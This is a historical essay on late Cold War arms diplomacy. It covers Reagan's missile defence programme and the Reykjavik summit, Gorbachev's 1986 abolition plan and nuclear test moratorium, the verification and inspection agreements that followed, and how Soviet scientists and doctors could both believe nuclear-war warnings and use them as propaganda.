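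The shield might also stop more than 60 per cent of the smaller salvo. If it stops 600 of 1,000 warheads because it has only 600 interceptors, it could in principle stop all 100. The surviving warheads would probably also arrive in disorder, because the attacker would have struck command posts and radars.

American analysts assumed that Soviet planners wanted the same thing from missile defences that Andropov accused Reagan of wanting. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes an American intelligence estimate from the period. The agencies thought Moscow would have little confidence in its defences against a full American attack, but would see "considerable value in reducing the impact of a degraded U.S. retaliatory attack".

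Still, 40 nuclear explosions would be the worst disaster in American history, and the real arsenals were much bigger. Reagan's figures at Reykjavik imply that the Soviet Union had about 9,000 warheads on ballistic missiles. The same first strike and the same shield would have let 360 of them through. No sane president would have risked that, but the risk would look smaller as the arsenals shrank, because the shield might matter far more against 1,000 warheads than against 9,000. Moscow therefore had a reason to demand limits on defences before it agreed to disarm.

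### The first Soviet responses

Podvig reconstructs what Soviet officials did about SDI from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry at the Central Committee. In 1983 they did very little. The commission that oversaw the arms industry planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of that year, and Podvig could link none of them to Reagan's initiative. Andropov's public alarm seems to have run ahead of any official work. However, SDI did not formally exist until January 1984, so officials did not yet have much to study.

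When Soviet scientists studied SDI, they were sceptical. Velikhov chaired an official commission that thought prototype laser and particle-beam weapons unlikely before about 2000. The Soviet Union had learned how hard the problem was from its own high-powered laser programme, which it ended in 1978 because the lasers could not intercept warheads. Velikhov also helped lead a group of scientists who worked with Americans and published reports on SDI. Podvig thinks it almost certain that the commission's secret conclusions were very close to the group's public ones. If so, the Soviet scientists were more candid about missile defence than about nuclear winter.

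The arms industry went ahead despite their scepticism. In July 1985 the leadership approved two large programmes, D-20 for defences on the ground and SK-1000 for weapons in space. They were meant to have the technology ready by 1995 in case Moscow decided to deploy its own layered defence. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and their managers bundled them together partly to secure money. SK-1000 also covered the Mir space station and ordinary communications satellites. The size of the two programmes is therefore poor evidence of how much SDI frightened anyone.

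### The offer to share

Gorbachev asked for the Reykjavik meeting in September 1986. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) uses the briefing papers to show that American officials expected him to be coy and to do little more than prepare for a later summit. In Moscow, meanwhile, Gorbachev was telling his staff that the ultimate goal was the complete "liquidation" of nuclear weapons.

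On the afternoon of 11 October Reagan addressed the first-strike fear. According to the American notes, published as the National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), he said that the United States neither had nor wanted the ability to strike first and then use its defences against retaliation. To settle the matter, he proposed a treaty that would eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles and commit the United States to sharing the benefits of missile defence.

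Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously. The United States would not sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or even milk factories, he said, and sharing its most advanced technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan answered that he would give up the project if he thought the United States would not share its benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained.

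Reagan probably meant his promise to share missile defenses, but Gorbachev was right to give it little weight. Reagan would leave office in January 1989, long before the system would be ready, and most of his advisers opposed sharing it. He also made sharing conditional on eliminating the missiles, so Moscow would have given up its best weapons relying on a promise that a later president would have to keep. That night Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiator Paul Nitze that the American plan required "an exceptional level of trust".

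Savranskaya and Blanton wonder what would have happened if Gorbachev had accepted the offer and left the Americans to deliver on it. He could at least have tested the offer by asking for something small and immediate, such as places for Soviet scientists in SDI laboratories, and he would have lost nothing if the Americans had refused.

### Ten minutes from abolition

Both sides kept notes of the final session on 12 October, and the two versions differ in wording but agree on the substance. Each delegation had drafted a text that would bind the two countries for ten years to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against missiles, and cut long-range nuclear arms by half in the first five years. In the second five years, the Soviets wanted to eliminate all remaining long-range arms, while the Americans wanted to eliminate only ballistic missiles, which would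 have let them keep their bombers.

At Reykjavik, Gorbachev kept asking why the second half of the American text no longer mentioned bombers. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986), Reagan replied that it would be fine with him "if we eliminated all nuclear weapons". Gorbachev said they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it." In the Soviet version, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan asked whether they meant to eliminate all nuclear explosive devices, including battlefield weapons and cruise missiles, and Gorbachev suggested listing them. Reagan proposed that their Geneva negotiators draft a treaty for Gorbachev to sign in the United States, and Gorbachev agreed.

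This is some of the best evidence that Reagan was sincere, since he was speaking in a closed room and went well beyond the text his advisers had just spent an hour preparing. It is weaker evidence of a workable plan, because nobody in that exchange asked what Britain, France and China would do with their weapons.

Gorbachev then turned to SDI. His draft banned tests of space-based defences outside the laboratory. The American draft allowed whatever research, development and testing the ABM Treaty permitted, but the two governments disagreed about what the treaty permitted. Reagan confirmed that his side had left out the word "laboratory" on purpose.

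Gorbachev argued that he could not destroy his missiles while the Americans tested a shield in space and prepared to deploy it. Reagan said that after ten years there would be no missiles left for the shield to stop. He compared it to the gas masks people had kept after banning poison gas, and wanted it in case a madman built the missiles again. According to the Soviet transcript, Gorbachev said he had heard about gas masks and maniacs probably ten times already. Reagan asked him to give way as a personal favour, because conservatives at home were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev answered that he could have understood a request to buy American grain, but that people in Moscow would call him a fool if he agreed to this.

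Neither man's position was as strong as he made it sound. Reagan could have kept most of SDI alive in laboratories for years, since its scientists still had much to learn. Gorbachev's own experts doubted that the Americans could build even prototypes of the main weapons before 2000, and he had told Reagan the day before that SDI was not at present a military concern. A suspicious observer could conclude that neither wanted abolition as much as he claimed, but each also had colleagues to face at home and was asking the other to accept a risk on trust. Podvig thinks the Soviet leaders wanted to curb SDI partly because they could not otherwise hold back their own arms industry, a motive Gorbachev did not mention to Reagan.

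According to the Soviet transcript, Reagan told Gorbachev as they parted, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway." The American note-taker left this out and recorded Gorbachev sending his regards to Nancy Reagan. In his diary, as Christopher Klein quotes it, Reagan wrote, "The price was high but I wouldn't sell." The entry suggests that he knew what he was giving up and valued SDI more than an immediate deal.

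### Reagan and his government

On the flight home from Reykjavik, Gorbachev told his aides that the summit had made him more of an optimist. He said he understood that Reagan had problems at home and was not completely free to decide. Two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan had shown "a caveman outlook and intellectual impotence", though he also called the meeting a breakthrough. The insults may have been meant for colleagues who thought he had offered too much. His remarks on the plane are probably closer to what he believed, since he had less need to impress his aides.

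U.S. officials soon gave Gorbachev reason to doubt Reagan again when they began to describe his offer as covering only ballistic missiles. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Dispute Reagan's Iceland Position*, Alexander Bessmertnykh, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, quoted Reagan as telling Gorbachev, "if that's what you want, all right". The quotation matches the Soviet transcript, in which Reagan is talking about bombers and shortly afterward suggests abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said on television that Reagan either could not or would not control the hawks in his administration.

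On 3 November Reagan signed a directive on what to do after Reykjavik. His staff had omitted his and Shultz's remarks about abolishing all nuclear weapons from its account of the meeting. Even the narrower plan to eliminate ballistic missiles made no progress, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, said it would require much more spending on conventional forces. Most of Reagan's government did not share the fear he professed, so a foreign leader who understood his character perfectly would still have misjudged American policy.

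### What changed by 1987

On 30 October 1986 the Politburo discussed letting the Americans test SDI components in the air and at sites on the ground, though not in space. This was a real concession, and Gromyko thought it a serious one. Savranskaya and Blanton slightly overstate it when they write that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula, since Reagan had also refused to rule out tests in space.

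Soviet planners also looked for ways to beat a shield cheaply. Two days after Reykjavik the Politburo asked the armed forces and the arms industry for countermeasures, and in July 1987 the Defence Council received two programmes. Faster-burning engines would shorten the time in which a laser could hit a rising missile, and spinning the missile would spread the laser's heat over its whole surface. The designers also studied a missile with up to ten separate second stages, which would give the defence many targets instead of one soon after launch. Other weapons would attack the satellites that an American shield depended on. Podvig stresses that most of these projects were fairly cheap and used proven technology. Moscow deployed none of the missile countermeasures, which it had planned in case arms talks failed or the Americans left the ABM Treaty.

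The ideas were not new, and some of the work had begun by 1984, but Gorbachev could now show his generals a programme that the arms industry said it could build. He no longer had to decide whether Reagan was telling the truth about SDI, because Soviet missiles could get through it either way.

Gorbachev's priorities had shifted too. In 1985 his government had rushed to build Skif-DM, a test craft for a laser weapon in space. By early 1987 it was cancelling the craft's experiments, including one that would have tracked targets with a small laser, because they would have undercut the Soviet case against testing weapons in space. The Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. The rocket worked on 15 May, but a software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit, which probably spared Moscow a good deal of embarrassment. In Washington that December, Gorbachev signed the treaty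 on intermediate-range missiles without a limit on SDI.

### Did SDI help or hinder?

Lettow thinks SDI helped bring Soviet leaders to negotiate seriously, because they feared what it would do to them economically and technologically and wanted to constrain it. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, also believes it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. A historian writing in War on the Rocks puts more weight on people, crediting the agreements of December 1987 to Reagan's ambition, Nitze's bureaucratic skill and Gorbachev's own wish to reduce or eliminate nuclear weapons.

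Podvig thinks SDI hindered arms control. If Moscow had been desperate to stop SDI, it should have significantly changed its positions on missiles by the time it returned to arms talks after its 1983 walkout, but it had not. He also finds no sign that SDI strained the Soviet economy, since the expensive projects in the Soviet response were already under way. His documents come from the arms industry, however, so they are better evidence of what Moscow spent than of what Gorbachev feared it would have to spend later. Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* criticizes most other writing on SDI for relying almost entirely on American sources.

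Lettow's best evidence is Reykjavik, where Gorbachev offered enormous cuts and demanded limits on SDI in return. But Gorbachev evidently wanted the cuts for their own sake, and asked for the limits so that he could make the cuts safely. If he had offered them only to stop SDI, he should have withdrawn them once it was clear that SDI would continue. Instead he signed one treaty in 1987 and another on long-range weapons in 1991. SDI may still have added to a general Soviet sense of falling behind, though evidence of that would be hard to find in any archive.

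SDI, Reagan's missile defense program, very probably delayed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The two sides had agreed on the outline at Reykjavik, but Gorbachev told Reagan that without limits on SDI testing there was "no package". They signed the treaty fourteen months later without those limits. Drafting and inspection rules would have taken some of that time in any case. It is much less likely that SDI prevented the abolition of nuclear weapons, because Reagan would have had to win approval at home for a treaty that most of his own advisers thought unwise.

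## What made Gorbachev's professions believable?

Washington came to believe Gorbachev mainly because of his actions. He stopped nuclear tests, let in foreign inspectors, and gave up missiles and tanks in categories where the Soviet Union had the larger force. His boldest statement, the January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, convinced few American officials by itself.

### The plan of 15 January 1986

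The plan had three stages. Over five to eight years, the superpowers would halve the nuclear weapons that could reach each other's territory and eliminate their medium-range missiles in Europe. Britain, France and China would join from 1990, and by the end of 1999 everyone would have destroyed their last nuclear weapons, with on-site inspections. Gorbachev also wanted a ban on space weapons, which would have stopped SDI.

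When the Soviet ambassador delivered the plan, he told Shultz that Gorbachev would publish it within hours. According to the State Department, Shultz told John Poindexter, the national security adviser, that it was "very different from anything we have seen before". Kenneth Adelman, who ran the government's arms control agency, told Reagan in *Responding to Gorbachev's January Proposal* (1986) that the plan was "largely propaganda" and that Gorbachev was using the president's own dream as "bait to stop SDI". Weinberger dismissed its contents as "essentially warmed-over Soviet ideas" in the Department of Defense's *Choosing a Response to the Gorbachev Proposal*. Richard Perle thought a world without nuclear weapons would be a disaster, and according to Shultz he opposed even holding a meeting on the plan, in case Reagan ordered his staff to carry it out.

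The sceptics had some grounds for distrusting the plan's drafters. The National Security Archive traces the plan to the spring of 1985, when Akhromeev, by then chief of the General Staff, and Georgy Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, had a small group start drafting it. The drafters thought the Americans would almost certainly refuse, which would give Moscow a propaganda victory, and that if the Americans accepted, the Soviet Union could exploit its larger conventional forces. Andrei Grachev, Gorbachev's spokesman, later wrote that Gorbachev saw the plan as a way to revive stalled talks with a president who had said he wanted the same thing. Grachev thought that by adopting it, Gorbachev also "trapped" his generals into supporting deep cuts. Grachev was loyal to Gorbachev, but what Gorbachev did over the next three years fits his account better than Adelman's.

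Gorbachev gave up almost nothing by making the announcement, and he could have dropped the timetable at any time. The West might have lost more, because even an insincere plan could slow its weapons programmes once people treated it as a real possibility. A staff paper attached to Poindexter (1986), in *Background Material for the February 3 NSPG Meeting on Responding to Gorbachev*, raised the question of why Britain should spend its limited money on the Trident missile if it expected to give up its nuclear weapons in about eight years.

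On 3 February Reagan discussed the plan with his senior advisers. According to the minutes of the National Security Planning Group (1986), they disagreed about Gorbachev's motives but largely agreed on how to test him. Adelman suggested offering a draft treaty on intermediate-range missiles. If the Soviets then backed away from inspection, the United States could challenge them "to live with their own speeches". Casey also wanted to test what Moscow was saying about verification, and Weinberger wanted a vigorous discussion of it "to smoke them out". He opposed publicly calling the plan a publicity stunt because he thought this would slow the Geneva talks.

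According to the minutes, Reagan said the Soviets should be made to "expose the fact that they are not really serious". He was friendlier in his diary that day, writing, "Some wanted to tag it as publicity stunt. I said no." He may have sounded tougher in the meeting for the sceptics' benefit. Either way, he wanted to agree with the goal and ask for details, which was sensible whether or not Gorbachev was bluffing.

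Reagan replied on 22 February that the proposals were "significant and positive", but his only new offer was on intermediate-range missiles. His negotiators had orders to refuse any talks on the plan's later stages. Gorbachev concluded that Washington had dismissed him. In April he asked visiting American congressmen why, if the plan was propaganda, nobody would "catch Gorbachev at his word". Reagan's advisers had discussed doing almost exactly that, but Gorbachev did not know it.

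### The test moratorium

Gorbachev had already stopped Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He invited the Americans to do the same, but they refused. He extended the halt several times. In March 1986, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban*, he said it would last until the next American test. That test came on 10 April, and the Soviet news agency announced that the halt was over. After the Chernobyl accident, Gorbachev extended it anyway, and Soviet testing did not resume until 26 February 1987.

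American officials suspected that the testing halt had required no sacrifice from Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets to End Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* quoted a British newsletter as saying that NATO believed the Soviets had first finished the tests they needed for two new missiles, the SS-24 and SS-25. This is plausible, and it would mean that Moscow gave up little in the first months. But weapons designers would eventually need more tests, so each extension was a greater sacrifice than the last.

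In December 1986, five senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, warned the party's Central Committee that extending the Soviet halt to nuclear testing "might cause harm to our security". Their secret paper, published by the Wilson Center as *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), noted that the United States had carried out 23 tests during the halt. The officials also planned for publicity. They proposed to hold the number of tests in 1987 to about the level before the halt, to keep the goodwill it had earned. They wanted to announce the decision on 11 or 18 December, both Thursdays, because Western media gave the fullest coverage to world events at the end of the week. Moscow issued its statement on the 18th.

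The paper shows that the same people made a real sacrifice and ran a calculated campaign. American analysts had noticed both using only published material. FBIS (1986), the government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, judged that Gorbachev's extension of the test moratorium that August was aimed mainly at Western critics of Reagan. It also observed that he had gone to unusual lengths to justify the decision to Soviet viewers, which suggested that he was under pressure at home to resume testing.

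Washington's refusal to join the Soviet halt to nuclear testing did not depend on whether Gorbachev was sincere. Reagan's spokesman, Larry Speakes, said nuclear weapons were still an important part of the American deterrent and the United States needed to test them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. Reagan instead proposed better ways to verify a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and said some Soviet tests had probably broken it.

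The American charge that Moscow had exceeded the limit on the size of nuclear tests was probably mistaken. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, explained that the rock deep beneath the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, weakens seismic waves less than the rock beneath Nevada. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks bigger from far away than one of the same size in Nevada, and American officials had not corrected enough for the difference. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was campaigning for a test ban, but he cited a separate review of the seismic evidence, and his own first measurements also suggested that Moscow had kept to the limit.

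### Seismologists in Kazakhstan

Cochran had those measurements because the Soviet government had let Americans set up instruments near the test site. Velikhov knew that American officials were hinting at secret Soviet tests, and in Copenhagen in October 1985 he suggested to Frank von Hippel that some trusted outsiders might come and check. The Reagan administration would not allow the US Geological Survey to take part, but the NRDC could. Velikhov signed an agreement with the group in May 1986, and the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. The first station opened on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site.

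It is unclear who in Moscow had approved this. In 1987 Cochran said that Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea before he signed. Cochran (2026), in *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran*, says that Velikhov never got all the permissions he needed. When the team reached Moscow with 20 tons of equipment, officials would not let the team travel to the site until Cochran and Velikhov signed a memorandum saying that the project did not need to record nuclear tests.

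Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, add a story that Velikhov told von Hippel. After hardliners in the Politburo objected strongly to the project, Gorbachev suggested dropping it. Velikhov replied, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." Velikhov liked telling stories that flattered him, but this one fits Cochran's later account. If it is true, the most striking Soviet gesture of 1986 began as Velikhov's own gamble. Gorbachev still deserves credit for letting the stations stay, since he could have sent the Americans home.

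When Soviet testing resumed, the government insisted that the stations shut down around each test. A military officer flew in a few days beforehand to seal the instruments and came back the day after the explosion. Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the stations were meant to show that nobody was testing in secret, and an order to switch off gave the Americans advance notice of a test. He was right in principle, but the teams had trouble getting back to restart the equipment. In the first weeks the stations were off about half the time, long enough for a small extra test to go unrecorded.

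The American government made it hard for Soviet scientists to do the same in Nevada. It gave them seven-day visas and barred them from the station sites unless they first watched an American nuclear explosion and a demonstration of the Pentagon's preferred way of measuring one. Congress was more receptive. Von Hippel thinks the project had a "huge impact" there, because Kennedy and Khrushchev had once failed to agree on a test ban over a difference of a few inspections a year, and now Americans were living beside the Soviet test site. In 1992 Congress forced the government to phase out American tests, too late for Gorbachev, who had already lost power.

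### The Stockholm agreement

In September 1986 the Soviet government formally agreed to inspections on its territory, which Khrushchev had called spying. A conference of 35 states in Stockholm had spent almost three years on ways to make a surprise attack in Europe harder to prepare. The states agreed to announce large military exercises in advance, invite observers, and let other members inspect their territory on demand. Each state had to accept only a small number of inspections, but could not refuse them. "Until the quota has been used up, we would have to accept them," the Soviet delegate, Oleg Grinevsky, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK On-Site Checks in Breakthrough at Talks*.

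The concession revealed few secrets because so few inspections were allowed. Gorbachev faced more difficulty at home, where the KGB and much of the military opposed it. He had Marshal Akhromeev announce it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tough Security Issues Remain, but Optimism Marks Last Days of Stockholm Talks* reported. Akhromeev addressed the conference in civilian clothes, then changed into uniform to take reporters' questions. He was chief of the General Staff, which would find it harder to obstruct inspectors after he had promised to let them in.

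In a 1986 statement, Reagan welcomed the first East–West accord to allow inspection of military activities on Soviet soil (Reagan Library, 1986). He added that a treaty cutting forces would need very different inspections. His reservation was fair, since inspectors visiting an army exercise cannot see what is inside a missile factory.

### The missiles and the tanks

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 met that objection. Under the treaty, American inspectors would live outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors would live outside a factory in Utah. The United States set up the On-Site Inspection Agency to carry out its side of the inspections. During the talks, most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspection came from the Soviet side, according to the National Security Archive (2019).

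The treaty also avoided McCloy's old problem of counting the missiles a state kept, because it banned the whole class. Inspectors did not need to know how many a country had started with, since a single missile found after the deadline would prove a violation.

The INF Treaty's terms went back to 1981, when Reagan offered to cancel NATO's planned missiles if Moscow scrapped the SS-20s it had already deployed. Moscow called this a propaganda ploy, and some in the West suspected the same, because the Americans were offering to give up missiles they did not yet have. The American drafters, like Akhromeev's group in 1985, had expected a refusal. Both governments thus ended up carrying out proposals their own officials had written partly for effect.

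The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, which is some of the best evidence that Gorbachev wanted more than praise. But the sacrifice was smaller than it appears, because the treaty also removed the Pershing IIs that Soviet planners feared, and Moscow kept longer-range missiles that could hit the same targets in Europe as the SS-20s it gave up.

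In December 1988 Gorbachev announced troop cuts without asking the West for anything in return. Von Hippel and Kurokawa say that he promised to remove 5,000 tanks and other equipment from Eastern Europe. This was probably his most convincing act, because it reduced the advantage that Akhromeev had expected to exploit if the Americans gave up nuclear weapons. It also addressed the American complaint, made by both Adelman and Shultz in 1986, that abolition would have to wait until the two sides' conventional forces were more equal. At the time Gorbachev grumbled to colleagues that the Americans were changing the subject, but added that "we are prepared to resolve that issue as well".

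Khrushchev had also sent soldiers home without a treaty, but he thought missiles had made them unnecessary. Gorbachev was cutting tanks after giving up missiles. The new president, George H.W. Bush, nevertheless began by reviewing policy towards Moscow. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe then required much deeper Soviet cuts.

### A radar and a secret programme

Gorbachev's government was not equally honest about everything. The ABM Treaty required each country to put new early-warning radars on its borders, facing outwards, so that they could not help to guide a missile defence of the interior. The Soviet Union had built a large one deep inland, near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. American officials protested for years, and *National Security Decision Directive 313* instructed the American delegation to a review of the treaty to press for the radar to be dismantled. Moscow did not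 admit until 1989 that the radar violated the treaty.

Velikhov took Cochran and three congressmen to see the radar in 1987. Cochran agrees with the Pentagon that the radar broke the treaty, but not that it was meant to direct missile interceptors. The visitors measured the distance between the receivers and worked out that the wavelength was too long for that. The Soviet government showed foreigners the radar two years before it admitted the violation. American charges of cheating also varied in reliability, since the one about the radar was right but the one about test explosions was probably wrong.

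The biological weapons programme was much worse. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning such weapons, but it kept a large secret programme going through the Gorbachev years, partly under Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian enterprise. The convention did not provide for inspectors, and those counting missiles at Votkinsk under the INF Treaty had no right to enter laboratories. It would have been a serious mistake to conclude from that treaty that Moscow now kept all its promises.

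The Soviet germ-weapons programme does not show that Gorbachev was lying about nuclear weapons. He could dread nuclear war and still tolerate the programme, or lack the power or the will to stop it. Western governments had good reason to trust him on missiles because they could check the missiles, but they could not check his claims about germ weapons in the same way.

### Why Shultz moved before Weinberger

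Shultz was ready to bargain with Gorbachev well before many of his colleagues, but he did not claim to know what Gorbachev was thinking. In *Responding to Gorbachev's Arms Control Proposal*, Shultz (1986) told Reagan that some people would call Gorbachev's plan cynical propaganda, and added, "Who knows." He wanted an American counter-proposal that would lead to serious talks if Gorbachev was interested and help Reagan win the public argument if Gorbachev was not. The first stage would be "fail-safe", because SDI would continue and Britain and France would keep their weapons. Shultz also told his staff that the Soviet Union was a superpower only because of its nuclear weapons and missiles, so he thought the United States might gain from getting rid of them.

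Weinberger judged the plan by past Soviet behaviour. He wrote that Moscow always ignored American proposals and put forward its own, hoping Washington would respond. He was also protecting SDI, and any concession that tempted Gorbachev was likely to restrict it. Six months later Casey was still warning that Soviet proposals were "clearly aimed at getting SDI". Both men were right that Gorbachev wanted to stop SDI, but he signed the INF Treaty while the programme continued.

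Some officials expected real cuts for reasons that had little to do with fear. A paper of 7 January 1986 from Matlock's files, now in the Reagan Library (1986), argued that Gorbachev wanted to gain time to revive the Soviet economy and hold down military spending. A leader who needs to save money has a good reason to keep an arms treaty, so anyone who accepted this analysis could expect serious offers even if they did not believe his warnings about the end of civilisation.

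The officials also started with different amounts of doubt. Suppose two of them agree that each of Gorbachev's major concessions was twice as likely to come from a sincere leader as from a tactician. An official who starts out 50 per cent sure of Gorbachev's sincerity needs two concessions to reach 80 per cent, while one who starts at 20 per cent needs four. Counting the moratorium, Stockholm, the INF Treaty and the tank cuts, the first official would reach 80 per cent in September 1986 and the second in December 1988. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the concessions as independent, when a shortage of money could explain several of them.

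Gorbachev's actions would never have persuaded an official who thought a mere tactician would have done all the same things. Edward Rowny, Reagan's special adviser on arms control, may have come close to this view. In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Rowny recalled that Gorbachev had made his offer public, and said the offer was "clearly" meant only for its effect on world opinion. Yet Rowny had helped write the American reply, which he described as a way to find out whether the Soviets were serious.

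## How can a state believe a warning and exploit it at once?

A Soviet warning could easily be both sincere and propaganda, though Western officials often asked which it was. The people who believed the warning were often not the ones who ran the campaign. Someone who believed it could also see nothing wrong with using it politically. And officials who prepared a message for foreigners could end up believing it themselves.

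### The modellers and the organiser

Nikita Moiseyev's computing centre had a climate model before anyone had a political use for it. According to *The Power of Systems*, a history of scientific contacts across the Iron Curtain (Rindzevičiūtė, 2016), Moiseyev set up laboratories for climate and ecology in 1976 to study how human activity, especially carbon dioxide emissions, affected the planet. Aleksandrov later ran an American model on a Cray computer in Colorado. The centre's machine in Moscow could not handle the video output, so he filmed the screen with a handheld camera and posted the film home. Moiseyev then flew 3,000 kilometres to Novosibirsk, where specialists recognised a typical Siberian anticyclone in the pictures. Producing propaganda would not have required this much effort.

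The centre had a working model by 1980, and neither man had much to do with disarmament campaigns before 1983. In *About the History and Modeling of Nuclear Winter*, Tarko, who built the centre's ecological model, recalls that Moiseyev was shocked when Aleksandrov showed him a graph of the falling temperatures before a conference in Helsinki that September. Tarko was there too, and says an elderly Finnish philosopher told him that he had gone through the whole war but had never been so scared. Tarko was writing almost 40 years later and is careless about the science, though he is probably more reliable about who was frightened. He insists that the Soviet and American forecasts were independent, but also writes that the scientists had agreed on a joint scenario.

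Golitsyn came to the subject through his work on Martian dust. In May 1983 he told a conference in Moscow that nobody in the world had an adequate model of the atmosphere after a nuclear war. He apparently did not know that Aleksandrov was building one at another institute of the same Academy. Goure saw such poor co-ordination as a possible sign that nobody senior took the danger seriously. It could also have arisen because the scientists were following their own interests rather than a plan.

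Stenchikov, who wrote the Soviet simulation with Aleksandrov, kept studying nuclear winter long after any Soviet campaign could have used his work. KAUST's *Professor Georgiy Stenchikov receives the Future of Life Award* (2022) describes him as still working in the field, often with his former American counterparts. A scientist has professional reasons to stay with the subject that made him known, but he is less likely to do so if he thinks it is a hoax.

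Velikhov connected these researchers to the peace campaign. In April 1983 he organised an appeal against Reagan's missile defence plan. The appeal, signed by more than 200 members of the Academy, did not mention the climate. According to Rindzevičiūtė, the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which he chaired from its founding that May, had the same main purpose. That summer he wrote to the Federation of American Scientists to ask whether its members still thought defence against nuclear missiles was futile. When they said they did, he invited von Hippel to Moscow. Nuclear winter gave the committee another argument, but the committee would have existed without it.

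At the conference that founded the scientists' committee, Boris Ponomarev, a secretary of the party's Central Committee, asked the scientists to show how terrible a nuclear war would be, to expose American disarmament proposals as deceptions, and to oppose the idea that both superpowers were equally to blame. Editors then chose what each audience would read. One physicist at the conference said that American bombs could burn every forest in the Soviet Union and that the ash would cloud the sun for everyone on Earth. Moscow News, a weekly for foreigners, printed the claim. The mass media for Soviet audiences left it out, and the Academy's journal printed a milder version that referred to 10 million square kilometres of forest.

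The scientists supplied the campaign with facts, but they also had political motives of their own. At a seminar in Leningrad in May 1984, Moiseyev said that science provided "a splendid political argument". Rindzevičiūtė, like the CIA, found the scientists more cautious with Western colleagues than with the general public. They told her in interviews that both scientific curiosity and the political implications had motivated them. Moiseyev also hoped the publicity would win attention for his ideas about humanity and the biosphere.

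### Chazov and the doctors

Yevgeny Chazov could both believe the doctors' warning and use it politically, because its main claim was true. The doctors said that after a nuclear war, medicine could do almost nothing for huge numbers of people with burns, wounds and radiation sickness.

International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War began with an American initiative. In March 1980, 654 American scientists and doctors appealed to Brezhnev and Carter to ban nuclear weapons. Brezhnev replied within days, praising their "humane and noble activities". In June, prominent Soviet doctors sent a message proposing a meeting, denouncing American policy and praising Soviet policy. Leaders of the American and Soviet groups met in Geneva late that year and founded the organization. Doctors from eleven countries attended its first congress, in the United States, in March 1981.

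In 1982 Chazov and two colleagues published a book in English on the danger of nuclear war. Goure counted 61 references in it, 42 of them to Western works, and most of the Soviet ones were about radiation sickness. That June his co-author Leonid Ilyin told viewers of Moscow television that a thousand nuclear explosions across Europe would cause 314 million casualties. Soviet viewers heard the warning too, but Soviet experts published no estimates of deaths in the Soviet Union itself. The doctors could describe the injuries accurately and still help Moscow by omitting those estimates.

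Chazov need not have been cynical to work this way. If he thought that frightened voters made war less likely and that the United States was the likelier aggressor, he would have seen frightening American voters as a way to prevent war. He could still have been wrong about which government needed more restraint.

When the physicians' organisation won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, critics attacked Chazov, who had signed a public letter denouncing Sakharov in 1973. Sergei Batovrin, the founder of the Moscow Trust Group, wrote to the New York Times that Soviet dissidents deserved Chazov's prize. Conn Nugent replied in the same newspaper that the winner was an organisation, not a person. Vladimir Brodsky, a doctor in the Trust Group, had written to Chazov in April 1985, and a Soviet court tried Brodsky later that year.

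Nugent was right about the prize, but he avoided the harder issue of how Chazov kept the good standing with the Kremlin that let the organisation work in the Soviet Union. Chazov had done so partly by lending his name to criticism of a man who also feared nuclear war. This gave the critics a strong case that he was a poor choice for a peace prize, but their case had no bearing on whether doctors could treat the victims of a nuclear war or whether Chazov believed they could not.

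### Malenkov's retreat

It was safer for a Soviet official to profess fear to foreigners than to his colleagues. In March 1954 Malenkov warned that a new world war would mean "the destruction of world civilization", following a similar warning by Eisenhower three months earlier. A few other Soviet leaders agreed with him, but Khrushchev and others overruled them. By late April Malenkov was saying instead that a Western attack would "inevitably lead to the ruin of the capitalist system".

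After Malenkov fell from power in 1955, the party journal Kommunist printed a direct attack on his thesis. The writer argued that if people thought atomic war would be suicide, they would conclude that the imperialists would never dare to start one, and would become complacent. The argument has some force, because a leader who says that nobody can survive a nuclear war gives his citizens a reason to ask why they should pay for the next bomb. But Malenkov's rivals had other reasons to want him gone, and Khrushchev later made disarmament a theme too, so the attack was probably as much about power as about doctrine. Later officials could still learn from it that a rival might use their fear against them.

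Soviet leaders were hearing the same warning in secret. Rindzevičiūtė describes a classified report from March 1954 in which Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet bomb programme, wrote that nuclear war would threaten "all life on Earth". Because the report was secret, he could not have written it to impress Western voters. Yet he also proposed publishing it under the names of people who did not work on atomic weapons, which would have hidden its origin. The government rejected the proposal, but Kurchatov evidently saw no contradiction between believing a warning and disguising its source.

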